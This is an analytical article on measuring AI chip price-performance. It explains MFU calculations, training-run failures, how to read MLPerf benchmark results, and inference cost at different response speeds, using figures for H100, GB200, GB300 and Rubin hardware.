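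The 6 is a rule of thumb for the number of operations per parameter per token. For each token, a model multiplies by each of its parameters (the numbers it learns) once and adds the result to a sum, which makes two operations per parameter. Training then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so only those count.

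Many developers save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them during the backward pass. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) distinguishes MFU from hardware FLOP utilization, which also counts this repeated work. Repeating the whole forward calculation raises the total from six operations per parameter to eight, so a run with an MFU of 42% would have a hardware utilization of 56%. MFU is the better measure for price-performance because the repeated work adds nothing to the trained model.

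The factor of 6 leaves out attention. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) adds a term for it that grows with the length of the text. For a model with the proportions of GPT-3, this term adds about 3% at 2,048 tokens. At 131,072 tokens, it would be 1.8 times as large as the rest of the total.

### A worked example

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) contains all the information needed for the calculation. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained this mixture-of-experts model, which has 37 billion active parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training took 2.664 million GPU-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips.

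- Operations: 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.29 × 10²⁴
- GPU-seconds: 2.664 million × 3,600 = 9.59 × 10⁹
- Achieved speed: 343 TFLOP/s per GPU

That is 35% of the chip's 16-bit peak of 989 TFLOP/s and 17% of its 8-bit peak. DeepSeek used a mixture of 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, so neither peak is exactly the right basis for comparison.

DeepSeek's own figures are higher. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) gives 432 TFLOP/s, or 43.7% of the 16-bit peak, when counting attention between every pair of tokens, and 385 TFLOP/s, or 38.9%, when counting only the half that the model needs. The difference, 47 TFLOP/s, is half of the attention work. Subtracting the other half from 385 leaves 338, so attention accounts for nearly all of the gap between DeepSeek's figures and the simple estimate. The run's MFU ranges from 17% to 44%, depending on the method.

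The reported GPU-hours may also leave out interruptions. The technical report gives a rate of 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, and multiplying that by 14.8 trillion tokens gives exactly 2.664 million GPU-hours. The total could therefore be a steady rate scaled up to the full run.

Some analysts calculate MFU against the chip's 16-bit peak whatever format the run uses, as *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026) does. This can push MFU above 100%. The June 2026 edition of NVIDIA's *Performance* lists 3,575 TFLOP/s per GB300 for training Llama 3.1 405B in FP4, which is 143% of the chip's 16-bit peak but 24% of its dense 4-bit peak. A fixed denominator is convenient for comparing speeds, but the resulting MFU doesn't measure how much of the chip's capacity a lower-precision run uses.

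### Why chips fall short

Specification sheets normally give the peak at the boost clock, a high clock speed that the chip can hold only while its power and temperature allow. If a chip with a 1.90 GHz boost clock can sustain only 1.60 GHz, the lower clock speed alone reduces its peak by 16%. Power also explains why Blackwell chips have different peaks. SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia Blackwell Perf TCO Analysis* gives 16-bit figures of 1,750 TFLOP/s for the B100, 2,250 for the B200 and 2,500 for the liquid-cooled GB200. The B100 had to run at a lower clock speed to fit servers designed for the H100.

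A chip falls short of its peak even when it only multiplies matrices. In a large-matrix test by Kim and colleagues, the Gaudi 2 ran at 70% of the H100's speed. The Gaudi 2's 8-bit peak is about 860 TFLOP/s, so the H100 can't have exceeded 62% of its own peak, though it was drawing almost its full 700 watts. On a long, thin matrix, the H100 reached 7% of its peak and the Gaudi 2 reached 29%. Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran timed a language-model layer on AMD's MI300A, and the share of the peak it reached in FP8 was less than half the share it reached in FP16.

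Multiplying thin matrices is slow because the chip uses each number only a few times after fetching it from memory. Splitting a model across more chips makes each chip's matrices thinner. For this reason, Patel and Nishball (2025), in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, divided each layer of GPT-3 among four H100s instead of eight, which kept one side of each chip's matrices at 3,072 numbers instead of 1,536.

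Memory bandwidth is becoming a tighter limit. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the bandwidth of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs doubled roughly every 3.3 years, while their FP16 speed doubled every 1.43 years. The number of operations a chip has to perform on each byte to stay busy has therefore doubled about every 2.5 years. MFU will fall unless software or chip design makes up for this.

Communication between chips can matter even more. The B300 and GB300 are nearly the same GPU, but fast links connect eight B300s in a server and 72 GB300s in a rack. In Nvidia's June 2026 results, the GB300 was 11% faster than the B300 at training a small model on eight GPUs, which exactly matches the difference in their 16-bit peaks. It was 79% faster at training DeepSeek-V3 on 256 GPUs. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so GPUs have to send tokens back and forth at every mixture-of-experts layer,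 and much of that traffic crosses slower links when only eight GPUs share the fast ones.

Communication can also use part of the chip's processing capacity. DeepSeek used up to 20 of the H800's 132 processing blocks to move data during training. Its GPUs also spent about 2.1 seconds of each 19.9-second training step waiting for each other, because DeepSeek split the model's layers among groups of GPUs that worked in sequence.

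### Failures in a real run

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a 22-day training run on 6,144 GB300s in unusual detail. The model, a mixture of experts with 23 billion active parameters, trained mainly in BF16. MFU was 21% when training ran smoothly but averaged 18%, because the run was slow to regain speed after each restart.

The run needed 103 recoveries, about one every 4.7 hours, excluding time the cluster spent on other work. Training typically resumed within ten minutes, but it took a median of 34 minutes to return to 90% of normal speed. In 19 cases, the run crashed again before fully recovering.

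Only 77% of the 22 days went into steps that contributed to the final model. Multiplying this by the average MFU of 18% gives about 14% of the peak for the whole period. An analyst who divides by TCO per productive hour should use 18% instead, because that cost already includes the lost time.

After the engineers made a batch of fixes, the productive share of the time rose to 92% for the last fifth of the steps. They had earlier shortened each step by 10% by replacing a routine for rescaling numbers. The old routine occupied so many processing blocks that the communication software had to wait, and the new one left more blocks free.

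The Beam figures also show how much MFU depends on the analyst's judgement. The developers got 21% by dividing by the B300's peak of 2,250 TFLOP/s. Dividing by the GB300's 2,500 gives 19%. They used only 64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack and kept the other eight as spares for less urgent work, and the MFU calculation doesn't count those eight. MFU fell to 7.7% in a later stage with texts of up to 512,000 tokens, but the calculation leaves out attention, so the chips were probably doing more useful work than that figure suggests.

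### MFU over time and between generations

Software updates can raise a chip's achieved speed for years after launch. Patel and Nishball trained GPT-3 on 128 H100s with successive versions of Nvidia's software. Between January and December 2024, MFU rose from 34% to 54% in BF16 and from 29.5% to 39.5% in FP8. At $1.42 per GPU-hour, the cost of training in FP8 fell from 72 to 54 cents per million tokens. In December, FP8 training was about 46% faster than BF16 despite its lower MFU, because FP8's peak is twice as high.

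These are benchmark results, and real training runs tend to do worse. The benchmark runs of Llama 3 405B in BF16 reached about 54% of peak on up to 2,304 H100s. Meta reported 41% when it trained the model on 16,000 H100s.

Blackwell has improved in the same way. According to NVIDIA, the GB300's speed on DeepSeek-V3 rose from 1,298 to 1,648 TFLOP/s in three months. Better overlap between communication and calculation contributed 8%, and a more even division of layers among the GPUs contributed 4%. JAX, another training framework, was further behind. NVIDIA reports that it became nearly ten times as fast on the same task in six months but still reached only 1,025 TFLOP/s. A buyer who tested the GB300 with JAX at the start of that period would have measured about 2% of its 8-bit peak.

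The improvements level off. In the August edition of NVIDIA's *Performance*, the DeepSeek-V3 speeds for the GB200 and GB300 are about 1% lower than in the June edition.

The next table shows achieved TFLOP/s per GPU with the June 2026 software, and the share of the dense peak for each format. But the H100's DeepSeek-V3 result is from the September 2025 edition of NVIDIA's *Performance*.

| Model and format | H100 | GB200 | GB300 |
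|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, FP8 | 822 (42%) | 2,129 (43%) | 2,646 (53%) |
| Llama 3.1 405B, FP4 | – | 2,944 (29%) | 3,575 (24%) |
| DeepSeek-V3, FP8 | 338 (17%) | 1,292 (26%) | 1,648 (33%) |

The GB200 was 2.6 times as fast as the H100 in FP8 on Llama, which uses all its parameters for every token. The ratio of their peaks is 2.5, so the specification sheets gave a good estimate of the speedup.

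Peak speed was a poor guide to the GB300's training performance. The GB300 has the same peak FP8 speed as the GB200, but it trained Llama 24% faster. Nvidia attributes gains of this kind to the GB300's larger memory and power budget. SemiAnalysis estimates that its hourly total cost of ownership (TCO) is also 24% higher, so the two chips did the same amount of work per TCO dollar. A comparison based only on peak FP8 speed would make the GB300 look about 20% worse per TCO dollar.

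Switching to a shorter number format raises training speed by much less than it raises the peak. Moving from FP8 to FP4 triples the GB300's peak but made Llama training only 35% faster. In the November 2025 edition of NVIDIA's *Performance*, moving DeepSeek-V3 from BF16 to FP8 doubled the peak but raised the achieved speed by 28% on the GB200 and 13% on the GB300.

### How a new chip can start behind and overtake

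A new chip matches an old one in achieved performance per dollar when:

new chip's MFU = old chip's MFU × cost ratio ÷ peak ratio

The GB200 costs 1.59 times as much per hour as the H100 on SemiAnalysis's TCO estimates and has 2.53 times its 16-bit peak. It therefore needs 63% of the H100's MFU to do the same amount of work per TCO dollar. An H100 with mature software reaches 54% MFU, so the GB200 would break even at 34%, which was the H100's MFU in January 2024. A GB200 that started at 30% would do 12% less work per TCO dollar than the H100. If its software later brought it to 54%, it would do 59% more.

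Measurements on DeepSeek-V3 follow roughly this course:

| Hardware and result | Tokens per second per GPU | TCO per hour | Million tokens per TCO dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| H800, DeepSeek's own run | 1,542 | $1.17 | 4.7 |
| H100, Nvidia, September 2025 | 1,297 | $1.17 | 4.0 |
| GB200, early Nvidia result | 2,330 | $1.86 | 4.5 |
| GB200, Nvidia, June 2026 | 4,969 | $1.86 | 9.6 |
| GB300, Nvidia, June 2026 | 6,338 | $2.31 | 9.9 |

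The costs are the July 2026 estimates in SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar*, and the H800 figures use the H100's cost. Nvidia reported the early GB200 result as 606 TFLOP/s, and converting that to a token rate assumes the same number of operations per token as in Nvidia's other results.

At first, the GB200 trained on about 5% fewer tokens per dollar than DeepSeek had on the older hardware. With later software, it trained on twice as many. But DeepSeek had tuned its software unusually well, and the early GB200 result was already 13% better than Nvidia's own H100 result.

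The table leaves out failures, which could easily have erased that 13% lead. In August 2025, Patel and Nishball reported that nobody had yet completed a large training run on GB200 racks, partly because the connections inside them were unreliable. Losing an extra 12% of running time to failures would have cancelled the lead.

Comparisons that mix old and new software exaggerate hardware progress. Nvidia compared the GB300's 1,648 TFLOP/s with an early GB200 result of 606 TFLOP/s and described the gain as roughly threefold in a single generation. The ratio is 2.7. Software improvements on the GB200 account for a factor of 2.1, and the newer hardware accounts for the remaining factor of 1.3.

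Rubin will probably go through the same process. At SemiAnalysis's TCO estimates, Rubin breaks even with the GB200 in FP8 at 55% of the GB200's MFU, but in FP16 it would need an MFU 21% above the GB200's. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) tested engineering samples of Rubin on inference in July, when its software was still early. Rubin's lead was larger against the GB200's 2025 results than against its current ones.

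### When to assume a constant MFU

A constant MFU is a reasonable assumption for a long trend in a single number format, if the models are similar and the software is mature. The H100 and GB200 had almost the same MFU when training Llama in FP8. An error in this assumption also affects estimates of yearly growth less over longer periods. If MFU doubled between the first chip in a series and the last, ignoring the change would understate yearly growth by a factor of 1.07 over ten years, but by 1.41 over two.

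The assumption fails when the number format changes, as the FP4 results show, or when developers change the kind of model they train. With the same June software, the GB200's MFU in FP8 was 43% on Llama but 26% on DeepSeek-V3. A trend that used Llama for older chips and DeepSeek-V3 for newer ones would show much less progress than a trend based on either model alone.

It is also unreliable for chips in their first year or two, when software can still improve their performance substantially. In 2024, software alone made the H100 57% faster at BF16 training, more than the typical annual gain of 49% in Epoch AI's peak price-performance trend. To isolate progress in hardware, an analyst should run both generations on current software. To measure what buyers got, it is better to compare each chip at the same age, such as a year after volume shipments began.

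## What MLPerf results show about hardware progress

MLPerf is a family of benchmarks in which companies run the same AI tasks on different hardware under common rules. MLCommons, a consortium with over 125 members and affiliates, runs the benchmarks. The training round published in June 2026 covers 95 systems from 24 organisations (MLCommons, 2026). MLPerf's training results are the largest public source of comparable measurements of training speed, but they do not include prices.

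### How the benchmarks work

MLPerf Training measures time to train, which is the number of minutes a system needs to train a given model on a given dataset to a target quality. *MLPerf Training Benchmark*, the 2020 paper that presented the suite, points out that some changes that raise the number of examples processed per second, a simpler measure, also make training take longer. For instance, a system that processes more examples before each update of the model (a larger batch) might get through 25% more examples per second, but if the model then needs 40% more examples to reach the target, training takes 12% longer.

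Training times also vary by chance. According to MLCommons' *MLPerf Training*, submitters run each test several times, and the official result is the average after dropping the fastest and slowest runs. The remaining error is roughly ±5%, or ±2.5% for image tests. If two results have independent errors of 5%, their ratio has an error of about 7%.

MLPerf results fall into two divisions. In the closed division, submitters must train the same model as the reference version. Dell Technologies' *mlperf training introduction*, written for an earlier round, adds that the data preparation, training method and quality target must also match. Submitters can still rewrite the software and choose among approved number formats. The open division allows a different model or training method, so its results are a poor basis for comparing hardware.

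MLCommons also labels each system by availability. Customers can buy or rent an "available" system. A "preview" system has to qualify as available by the next round. A third category covers research and internal systems. An analyst who needs a price should normally use results from available systems.

According to slides by Kanter, the head of MLPerf, submitters review all the submissions and raise objections, and they may borrow each other's training settings and resubmit. MLCommons then publishes the code and logs. It sometimes changes or withdraws a result later and records this in a public log.

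MLPerf Inference measures how fast a system runs a trained model. In the offline scenario, all requests are available at the start and the system can process them in any order. In the server scenario, requests arrive at random times, and the result is the highest rate at which the system can answer them within a time limit (Kisaco Research, *MLPerf, MLCommons, and improving benchmarking*). Some language models also have an interactive scenario with stricter limits.

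The choice of scenario can change the result substantially. NVIDIA reported that each GB300 generated 5,842 tokens per second on the model DeepSeek-R1 in the offline scenario of one round, but only 2,907 in the server scenario, which imposes a time limit. Six months later, the figures were 9,821 and 8,064, so the time limit reduced speed by 18% rather than by half.

### No price and no official speed per chip

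A published MLPerf result lists the submitter, the software, the system, and the type and number of accelerators, but not a price. Digital Matters' *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) notes that any cost per token quoted alongside the results therefore comes from a vendor. Nvidia also calculates its own per-GPU speeds by dividing a system's total by the number of GPUs, and acknowledges in footnotes that this is not a primary MLPerf metric.

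Unlike MLPerf, the database benchmark TPC-C has long required a price with every result. It is the best-known test from the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC), an industry body founded in 1988. Its headline figures include the number of transactions per minute and the system's price divided by that number. The price covers hardware, software and three years of maintenance. Sponsors must itemise it, and an independent auditor checks the result. Anyone can therefore rank TPC-C systems by price-performance without estimating prices.

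This rule would be hard to copy in MLPerf because data-centre accelerators rarely have list prices, and some submitters are cloud companies that rent out their systems or use chips of their own design. A rental price for a stated term would be easier to require, although a submitter could set a low price just for its submission.

Power measurements are optional, and few companies provide them. Genkina reports in *Nvidia’s Blackwell Conquers Largest LLM Training Benchmark* that only Lenovo did so in the v5.0 training round. The missing power data matters less than the missing prices, because electricity is a small part of the total cost of ownership (TCO).

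### Rubin against the GB300

Rubin's first training results came in November 2026, in round v6.1. NVIDIA (2026) compares Rubin's speed per GPU with the GB300's on all seven tests, using systems of equal size. The last two columns divide the gain in speed by the increase in hourly cost. That increase is a factor of 1.56 according to SemiAnalysis's July estimates, while Morgan Stanley's price for a Rubin rack implies about 1.85.

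| Test | GPUs per system | Speed, GB300 = 1 | Work per TCO dollar, SemiAnalysis cost | Work per TCO dollar, Morgan Stanley price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (large language model) | 1,024 | 1.94 | 1.24 | 1.05 |
| gpt-oss 20B (small language model) | 64 | 1.6 | 1.02 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (small language model) | 72 | 1.6 | 1.02 | 0.86 |
| Llama 2 70B (fine-tuning) | 72 | 1.5 | 0.96 | 0.81 |
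| FLUX.1 (image generation) | 72 | 1.5 | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3.5 397B (reinforcement learning) | 64 | 1.4 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| DLRMv4 (recommendations) | 128 | 1.4 | 0.90 | 0.76 |

Nvidia rounds the DeepSeek-V3 figure to 2. The times were 4.14 minutes for Rubin and 8.03 for the GB300, which gives 1.94.

Rubin's dense peak is 2.3 times the GB300's in FP4 and 3.5 times in FP8, but the measured gain was smaller than either ratio on every test. A prediction based on the FP8 peaks would have been 1.8 to 2.5 times too high. The FP16 ratio of 1.6 is closer to most of the results, but this is probably a coincidence, since Nvidia's recent training entries rely heavily on lower-precision formats.

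The geometric mean of the seven gains is 1.55, which almost exactly matches the increase in hourly cost that SemiAnalysis estimates. On average, Rubin did about as much training per TCO dollar as the GB300. It was clearly better value only on DeepSeek-V3, the largest model in the set. At the Morgan Stanley price, that lead shrinks to 5%, which is within the measurement error.

Rubin's position will probably improve, because this was its first round of training tests and the GB300 had already been through several rounds of tuning. Nvidia reports that reruns with newer software have shortened Rubin's times on three of the tests, but MLCommons has not verified those reruns.

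Rubin had already appeared in the v6.1 inference round in September. HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reports that a system with 72 Rubin GPUs was 95% faster than the GB300, apparently on DeepSeek-R1. The article doesn't give the number of GB300s, but if it was also 72, Rubin did about 1.25 times as much work per TCO dollar, nearly the same as for training DeepSeek-V3. (MLPerf Endpoints, a newer benchmark of complete AI services, shows much larger gains.)

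### Why a record is not a price-performance result

MLPerf publicity concentrates on the shortest times, and a company can shorten its time by using more chips. Multiplying the number of GPUs by the run's length in minutes gives GPU-minutes, the total hardware time used. The table shows GPU-minutes for DeepSeek-V3, with costs based on SemiAnalysis's estimates of $2.31 an hour for a GB300 and $3.61 for a Rubin GPU.

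| System | Round | Minutes | GPU-minutes | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 GB300s | v6.0 (June 2026) | 2.02 | 16,548 | $637 |
| 4,096 GB300s | v6.0 | 3.09 | 12,657 | $487 |
| 2,048 GB300s | v6.0 | 5.54 | 11,346 | $437 |
| 1,024 GB300s | v6.1 (November 2026) | 8.03 | 8,223 | $317 |
| 1,024 Rubin GPUs | v6.1 | 4.14 | 4,239 | $255 |

The June record of 2.02 minutes was four times as fast as the 1,024-GPU run in November, but it used twice as much GPU time and cost twice as much.

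These two runs come from different rounds, so cluster size doesn't explain the whole difference. Its effect can be estimated from the three June results, all from the cloud company CoreWeave, which describes the scaling as near-linear in MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0*. Going from 2,048 GPUs to 8,192 made training 2.7 times as fast and raised GPU-minutes by 46%. The remaining factor of 1.38, between the 2,048-GPU run in June and the 1,024-GPU run in November, reflects both the smaller cluster and five months of software work. Going from 2,048 to 4,096 GPUs added 12% to GPU-minutes. If going from 1,024 to 2,048 adds no more than that, better software and tuning account for a factor of at least 1.24.

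Large clusters waste GPU time because each chip does less work between exchanges of data. They also tend to need larger batches, and past a certain size, a larger batch makes the model need more examples to reach the target. The loss is small at moderate sizes. Koparkar (2026) reports in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* that going from 256 to 1,024 Rubin GPUs cut training time from 16 minutes to about four, at 97% efficiency.

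An older chip can hold the speed record. NVIDIA lists a cluster of 8,192 GB200s as the fastest system on Llama 3.1 405B in June, at 7.07 minutes. CoreWeave's 4,096 newer GB300s took 9.77 minutes but used 31% less GPU time and cost about 14% less. In November, the fastest DeepSeek-V3 run used 10,240 GB300s, although the newer Rubin was nearly twice as fast per GPU.

The same problem affects inference. AMD's cluster of 512 MI355X GPUs had the highest total speed on DeepSeek-R1 in September, ahead of Nvidia systems with 288 GPUs. At SemiAnalysis's TCO estimates, 512 MI355Xs cost $768 an hour and 288 Nvidia GB300s cost $665. AMD's cluster therefore had to be at least 15% faster to match Nvidia's price-performance, and the ranking doesn't show whether it was.

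Nvidia's own record-setting inference systems also fell short of its best throughput per GPU. In April's v6.0 round, four linked racks with 288 GB300s set the DeepSeek-R1 record in the server scenario at 1.56 million tokens per second, or about 5,400 per GPU. The best per-GPU result Nvidia lists for the same chip and scenario was 8,064, almost 50% higher.

### Separating software from hardware

The most reliable way to separate the two is to run old and new software on the same chips. Patel and Nishball did this with 128 H100s and found that a year of updates raised 16-bit training speed by 57%. MLPerf allows a rougher version, because companies often submit the same chip in successive rounds:

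total gain = software gain on the old chip × gain from the new chip in the same round

The first factor can be very large. Between the v5.1 and v6.0 inference rounds, six months apart, the GB300 became 2.77 times as fast on DeepSeek-R1 in the server scenario and 1.68 times as fast offline. On Llama 3.1 405B, an older and simpler model, it became 1.52 and 1.21 times as fast. At the 49% yearly growth in Epoch AI's hardware trend, gains of this size would take between six months and two and a half years. HardverFokusz.hu reports that software gave Nvidia a further speedup of up to 1.6 times by the September round.

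The speedup from software depends on the model as well as the chip. For the v6.0 training round, Nvidia combined many small operations into larger ones and moved the scheduling of each training step from the CPU to the GPU. These changes sped up training by about 8% for DeepSeek-V3 and 93% for gpt-oss 20B. An analyst who based a trend on gpt-oss 20B would attribute almost a doubling in speed to hardware unless they corrected for the software changes.

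The formula's estimate of Rubin's advantage over the GB300 depends heavily on which GB300 result is used. Measured in GPU-minutes on DeepSeek-V3, the advantage is a factor of 3.9 against the GB300's June record, 2.7 against the June run with 2,048 GPUs, and 1.9 against the GB300 in the same round at the same cluster size. Only the last figure is a reasonable estimate of the hardware gain. The 2.7 is that gain multiplied by the factor of 1.38 for software and cluster size.

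AMD's gains are harder to attribute to separate causes. AMD (2026) reports that it sped up fine-tuning of Llama 2 70B by a factor of 3.5 in just over a year by moving from the MI300X with an 8-bit format to the MI355X with a 4-bit one. The MI355X became 19% faster in the last seven months of that period, which leaves a factor of 2.9 for the combined effect of the new chip, the shorter format and earlier software work. The MI300X does not support 4-bit arithmetic, so rerunning the benchmark on it could not separate the effect of the chip from that of the format.

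Even a comparison within one round understates the improvement in hardware if the older chip has better software. Comparing the chips at the same age removes most of this bias, but the newer chip's results then include general software improvements, such as better algorithms, that would have helped the older chip too.

### Other problems with trends

MLPerf permits lower-precision number formats as long as the model reaches the target quality. NVIDIA used FP4 for training in v5.1. By v6.0, AMD and others had several FP4 methods of their own. In the same round, NVIDIA moved DeepSeek-V3's attention calculations from 16 bits to 8.

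The quality target is a safeguard that specification sheets lack, but the tests are short. At the speed Nvidia reported in June, the 8,223 GPU-minutes of the GB300 run are enough to process about 3 billion tokens, or 0.02% of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained the full model. A number format that works for 3 billion tokens may still cause problems in a run thousands of times as long. The developers of the Beam model trained mainly in BF16, even though their GB300s had fast FP4 arithmetic.

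MLCommons replaces tests as AI models change. The main test of large language model training used GPT-3 through v4.1, then Llama 3.1 405B from v5.0 in 2025 to v6.0, and has used DeepSeek-V3 since. *MLCommons Releases MLPerf AI Training v5.1 Results* (insideHPC, 2025) reported that two more tests changed in v5.1. Of the tests in v5.0, only the fine-tuning of Llama 2 70B remained in v6.1, less than a year and a half later.

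An analyst can link the old and new tests through a chip that ran both. If chip B is twice as fast as chip A on the old test, and chip C is 1.5 times as fast as B on the new one, then C is estimated to be three times as fast as A. But this assumes that B performs equally well on both tests. The GB300 was 1.24 times as fast as the GB200 at training Llama 3.1 405B in FP8 and 1.28 times as fast on DeepSeek-V3. That difference is small, but the H100 was far weaker on DeepSeek-V3 than on Llama, so an estimate that starts with the H100 would depend heavily on which chip links the two tests.

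MLPerf's rules can also change between versions. Digital Matters notes that v6.1 began allowing speculative decoding in two interactive inference tests. This technique predicts several tokens ahead and checks them all at once. A jump in scores on those two tests between v6.0 and v6.1 could come entirely from the new rule.

Growth in cluster size makes record training times fall faster than chips improve, but makes speed per GPU rise more slowly. Cisco reports in the MLCommons supplement that its systems kept 76% to 80% of their efficiency on language-model training when it doubled the number of GPUs. If chips improved by 49% a year and submitters doubled their clusters every year at 78% efficiency, speed per GPU would appear to grow by only 16% a year.

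Clusters have not grown steadily, which makes the bias hard to predict. Genkina reports that the largest system in v5.0 had 8,192 GPUs, although earlier rounds had entries with more than 10,000. An engineer at Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) told her that the company now needed four servers for a task that had once taken 16.

Companies choose which MLPerf tests to enter. Google submitted only an image-generation result in v5.0, using its own TPU, and only DeepSeek-V3 in v6.0, using Nvidia GPUs. It submitted more in November; Google (2026) mentions ten results on TPUs and Nvidia GPUs. Only Nvidia's hardware has results on all seven tests in v6.1, and about 80% of the closed-division submissions used it. Trends in MLPerf results therefore mostly reflect changes in Nvidia's products.

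Results missing from MLPerf probably tend to be weak ones, since a vendor has little reason to publish a bad score. Averaging each vendor's available results would therefore favour vendors that submit selectively. Comparing two vendors only on the tests they both entered removes part of this advantage, but the selective vendor still chose which tests to enter.

Submitters put more engineering into tuning a short test than most customers put into their own models. HPE showed that changing the training settings alone can cut training time almost tenfold on the same hardware. In the open division, its starting time for training Llama 3.1 405B on a single GB300 rack was 475 minutes. Shortening the warm-up, the early phase in which the model learns at a reduced rate, cut this to 158 minutes, and also using a smaller batch cut it to 50.

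HPE's result also suggests that fixed settings can put small systems at a disadvantage. Settings that suit thousands of GPUs may be wasteful on 72, and a customer with one rack could change them.

Other evidence suggests that companies besides a chip's designer can reproduce its tuned results. AMD reports that its partners' results on two language models were within 6% of its own, but the partners were also preparing benchmark entries, and ordinary customers may get less help. The benchmarking company KRAI tested Isambard AI, a British research supercomputer with Nvidia GH200 chips. Fine-tuning Llama 2 70B took 30% to 35% longer than on the same number of H200s, which have GPUs of the same generation. KRAI attributes most of the gap to the GH200s' lower power draw, about 510 watts compared with about 700 for the H200s.

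### Turning a result into work per dollar

An analyst should start with two closed-division results for available systems on the same test. To measure hardware progress, they should also come from the same round and use similar numbers of accelerators. MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require anyone who publishes a comparison to state any differences in these respects. The cost of each run is then:

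cost of run = accelerators × minutes ÷ 60 × cost per accelerator-hour

For DeepSeek-V3 on 1,024 GPUs, the GB300 run costs $317 and the Rubin run costs $255. Both runs do the same job, so Rubin does 317/255 = 1.24 times as much work per TCO dollar.

A cloud customer pays hourly rent, whatever the chip costs to own. If Rubin's hourly rent were more than 1.94 times the GB300's, training DeepSeek-V3 would cost the customer more on the newer chip.

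MLPerf times leave out most of the effect of failures. The Beam run needed a recovery about every 4.7 hours on 6,144 GPUs, so a test of a few minutes on 1,024 GPUs will normally finish without one. This doesn't affect a comparison between equally reliable chips, but if the newer chip is less reliable, the analyst should use the cost per productive hour. Rubin would lose its 24% advantage if its share of productive time were 19% lower than the GB300's.

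When no two systems have the same size, the best correction uses one submitter's results at several sizes in the same round, as CoreWeave provided for DeepSeek-V3. For example, to compare a run on 8,192 GB300s with a run on 2,048 of another chip, an analyst would first divide the GB300s' GPU-minutes by 1.46. Without such results, it is safer to leave the pair out than to assume perfect scaling.

The faster system can have worse price-performance even when the two systems are well matched. AMD reports that in v6.0 the MI355X came within 5% of Nvidia's B200 on fine-tuning Llama 2 70B and within 6% on training Llama 3.1 8B. SemiAnalysis estimates a total cost of ownership (TCO) of $1.50 an hour for the MI355X and $1.73 for the B200, so AMD's chip did roughly 8% to 10% more work per TCO dollar. However, the ratio of two MLPerf times has an error of about 7%, and a 10% error in either cost estimate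 would be enough to erase the lead.

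## Measuring inference cost at a fixed response speed

The cost per token of inference depends on the response speed, whereas a training run has a single cost because it ends when the model reaches its target. The same chip can serve many users slowly and cheaply or a few users quickly and expensively. Patel and colleagues estimated that running a DeepSeek model on B200s cost about $0.56 per million output tokens when each user received 50 tokens per second, and about $4 at 125 tokens per second. A figure for tokens per dollar is therefore hard to interpret without the response speed.

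Analysts use three measures of speed:

- Time to first token is how long a user waits between sending a request and receiving the first token of the answer.
- Interactivity is the number of tokens per second that each user receives after that.
- Throughput is the number of tokens per second that a chip or a whole system produces for all its users together.

Only throughput enters the cost formula:

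cost per million tokens = hourly cost × 1,000,000 ÷ (3,600 × tokens per second)

At $3 an hour, a chip that produces 1,000 tokens per second costs $0.83 per million tokens. If the operator serves fewer users so that each gets a faster response, and throughput falls to 250 tokens per second, the cost rises to $3.33 per million. The hourly cost can be the total cost of ownership or a rental price, but it must be for the same chips as the throughput. These figures apply only if the chips are busy for the whole hour.

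### Why each user slows down as others join

Inference has two phases, which strain different parts of a chip. In the first, called prefill, the chip processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel. It therefore uses each number it fetches from memory many times, and its arithmetic speed is usually the limit. It saves intermediate results for every token in a store called the KV cache.

In the second phase, called decode, the chip generates the answer one token at a time. For each new token, it reads the model's weights and the user's entire KV cache from memory but does only one token's worth of arithmetic with them. Memory bandwidth therefore usually limits decode speed.

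Serving users together makes decode much cheaper, because one reading of the weights produces a token for everyone. But each user also adds a cache to read and some arithmetic, so every step takes longer. As a simplified example, suppose that reading the weights takes 10 milliseconds, each user adds 0.1 milliseconds, and the chip costs $3 an hour:

| Users | Tokens per second per user | Throughput | Cost per million tokens |
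|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 99 | $8.42 |
| 10 | 91 | 909 | $0.92 |
| 100 | 50 | 5,000 | $0.17 |
| 400 | 20 | 8,000 | $0.10 |

Now suppose a new chip does everything twice as fast. It has 2.25 times the old chip's throughput at 20 tokens per second per user, 3 times at 50 and 11 times at 90. At 100, the old chip can't serve anyone, so the ratio is infinite. Comparisons near an old chip's top speed always show enormous gains, even if the new chip is only modestly better.

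When both phases run on the same chips, each new prompt interrupts the answers in progress. Large services often avoid this by giving each phase its own group of chips, which they can tune separately. This separation adds network traffic. Patel and colleagues calculate that an 8,192-token prompt to DeepSeek R1 creates about 500 megabytes of cache, all of which has to cross the network before the answer can continue.

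### InferenceX and the shape of the curve

InferenceX, which SemiAnalysis launched in October 2025 as InferenceMAX, measures throughput across a range of response speeds. Chen and colleagues describe the original tests, which used three open models: Llama 3 70B, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. Each model handled prompts and answers of three lengths:

| Type of work | Prompt tokens | Answer tokens |
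|---|---|---|
| Chat | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Reasoning | 1,024 | 8,192 |
| Summarising | 8,192 | 1,024 |

The testers repeat each run with 4, 8, 16 and more simultaneous requests, and with different ways of dividing the model among chips. They keep only the results that no other result beats on both throughput and interactivity. Joining these results gives the chip's curve, known as a Pareto frontier.

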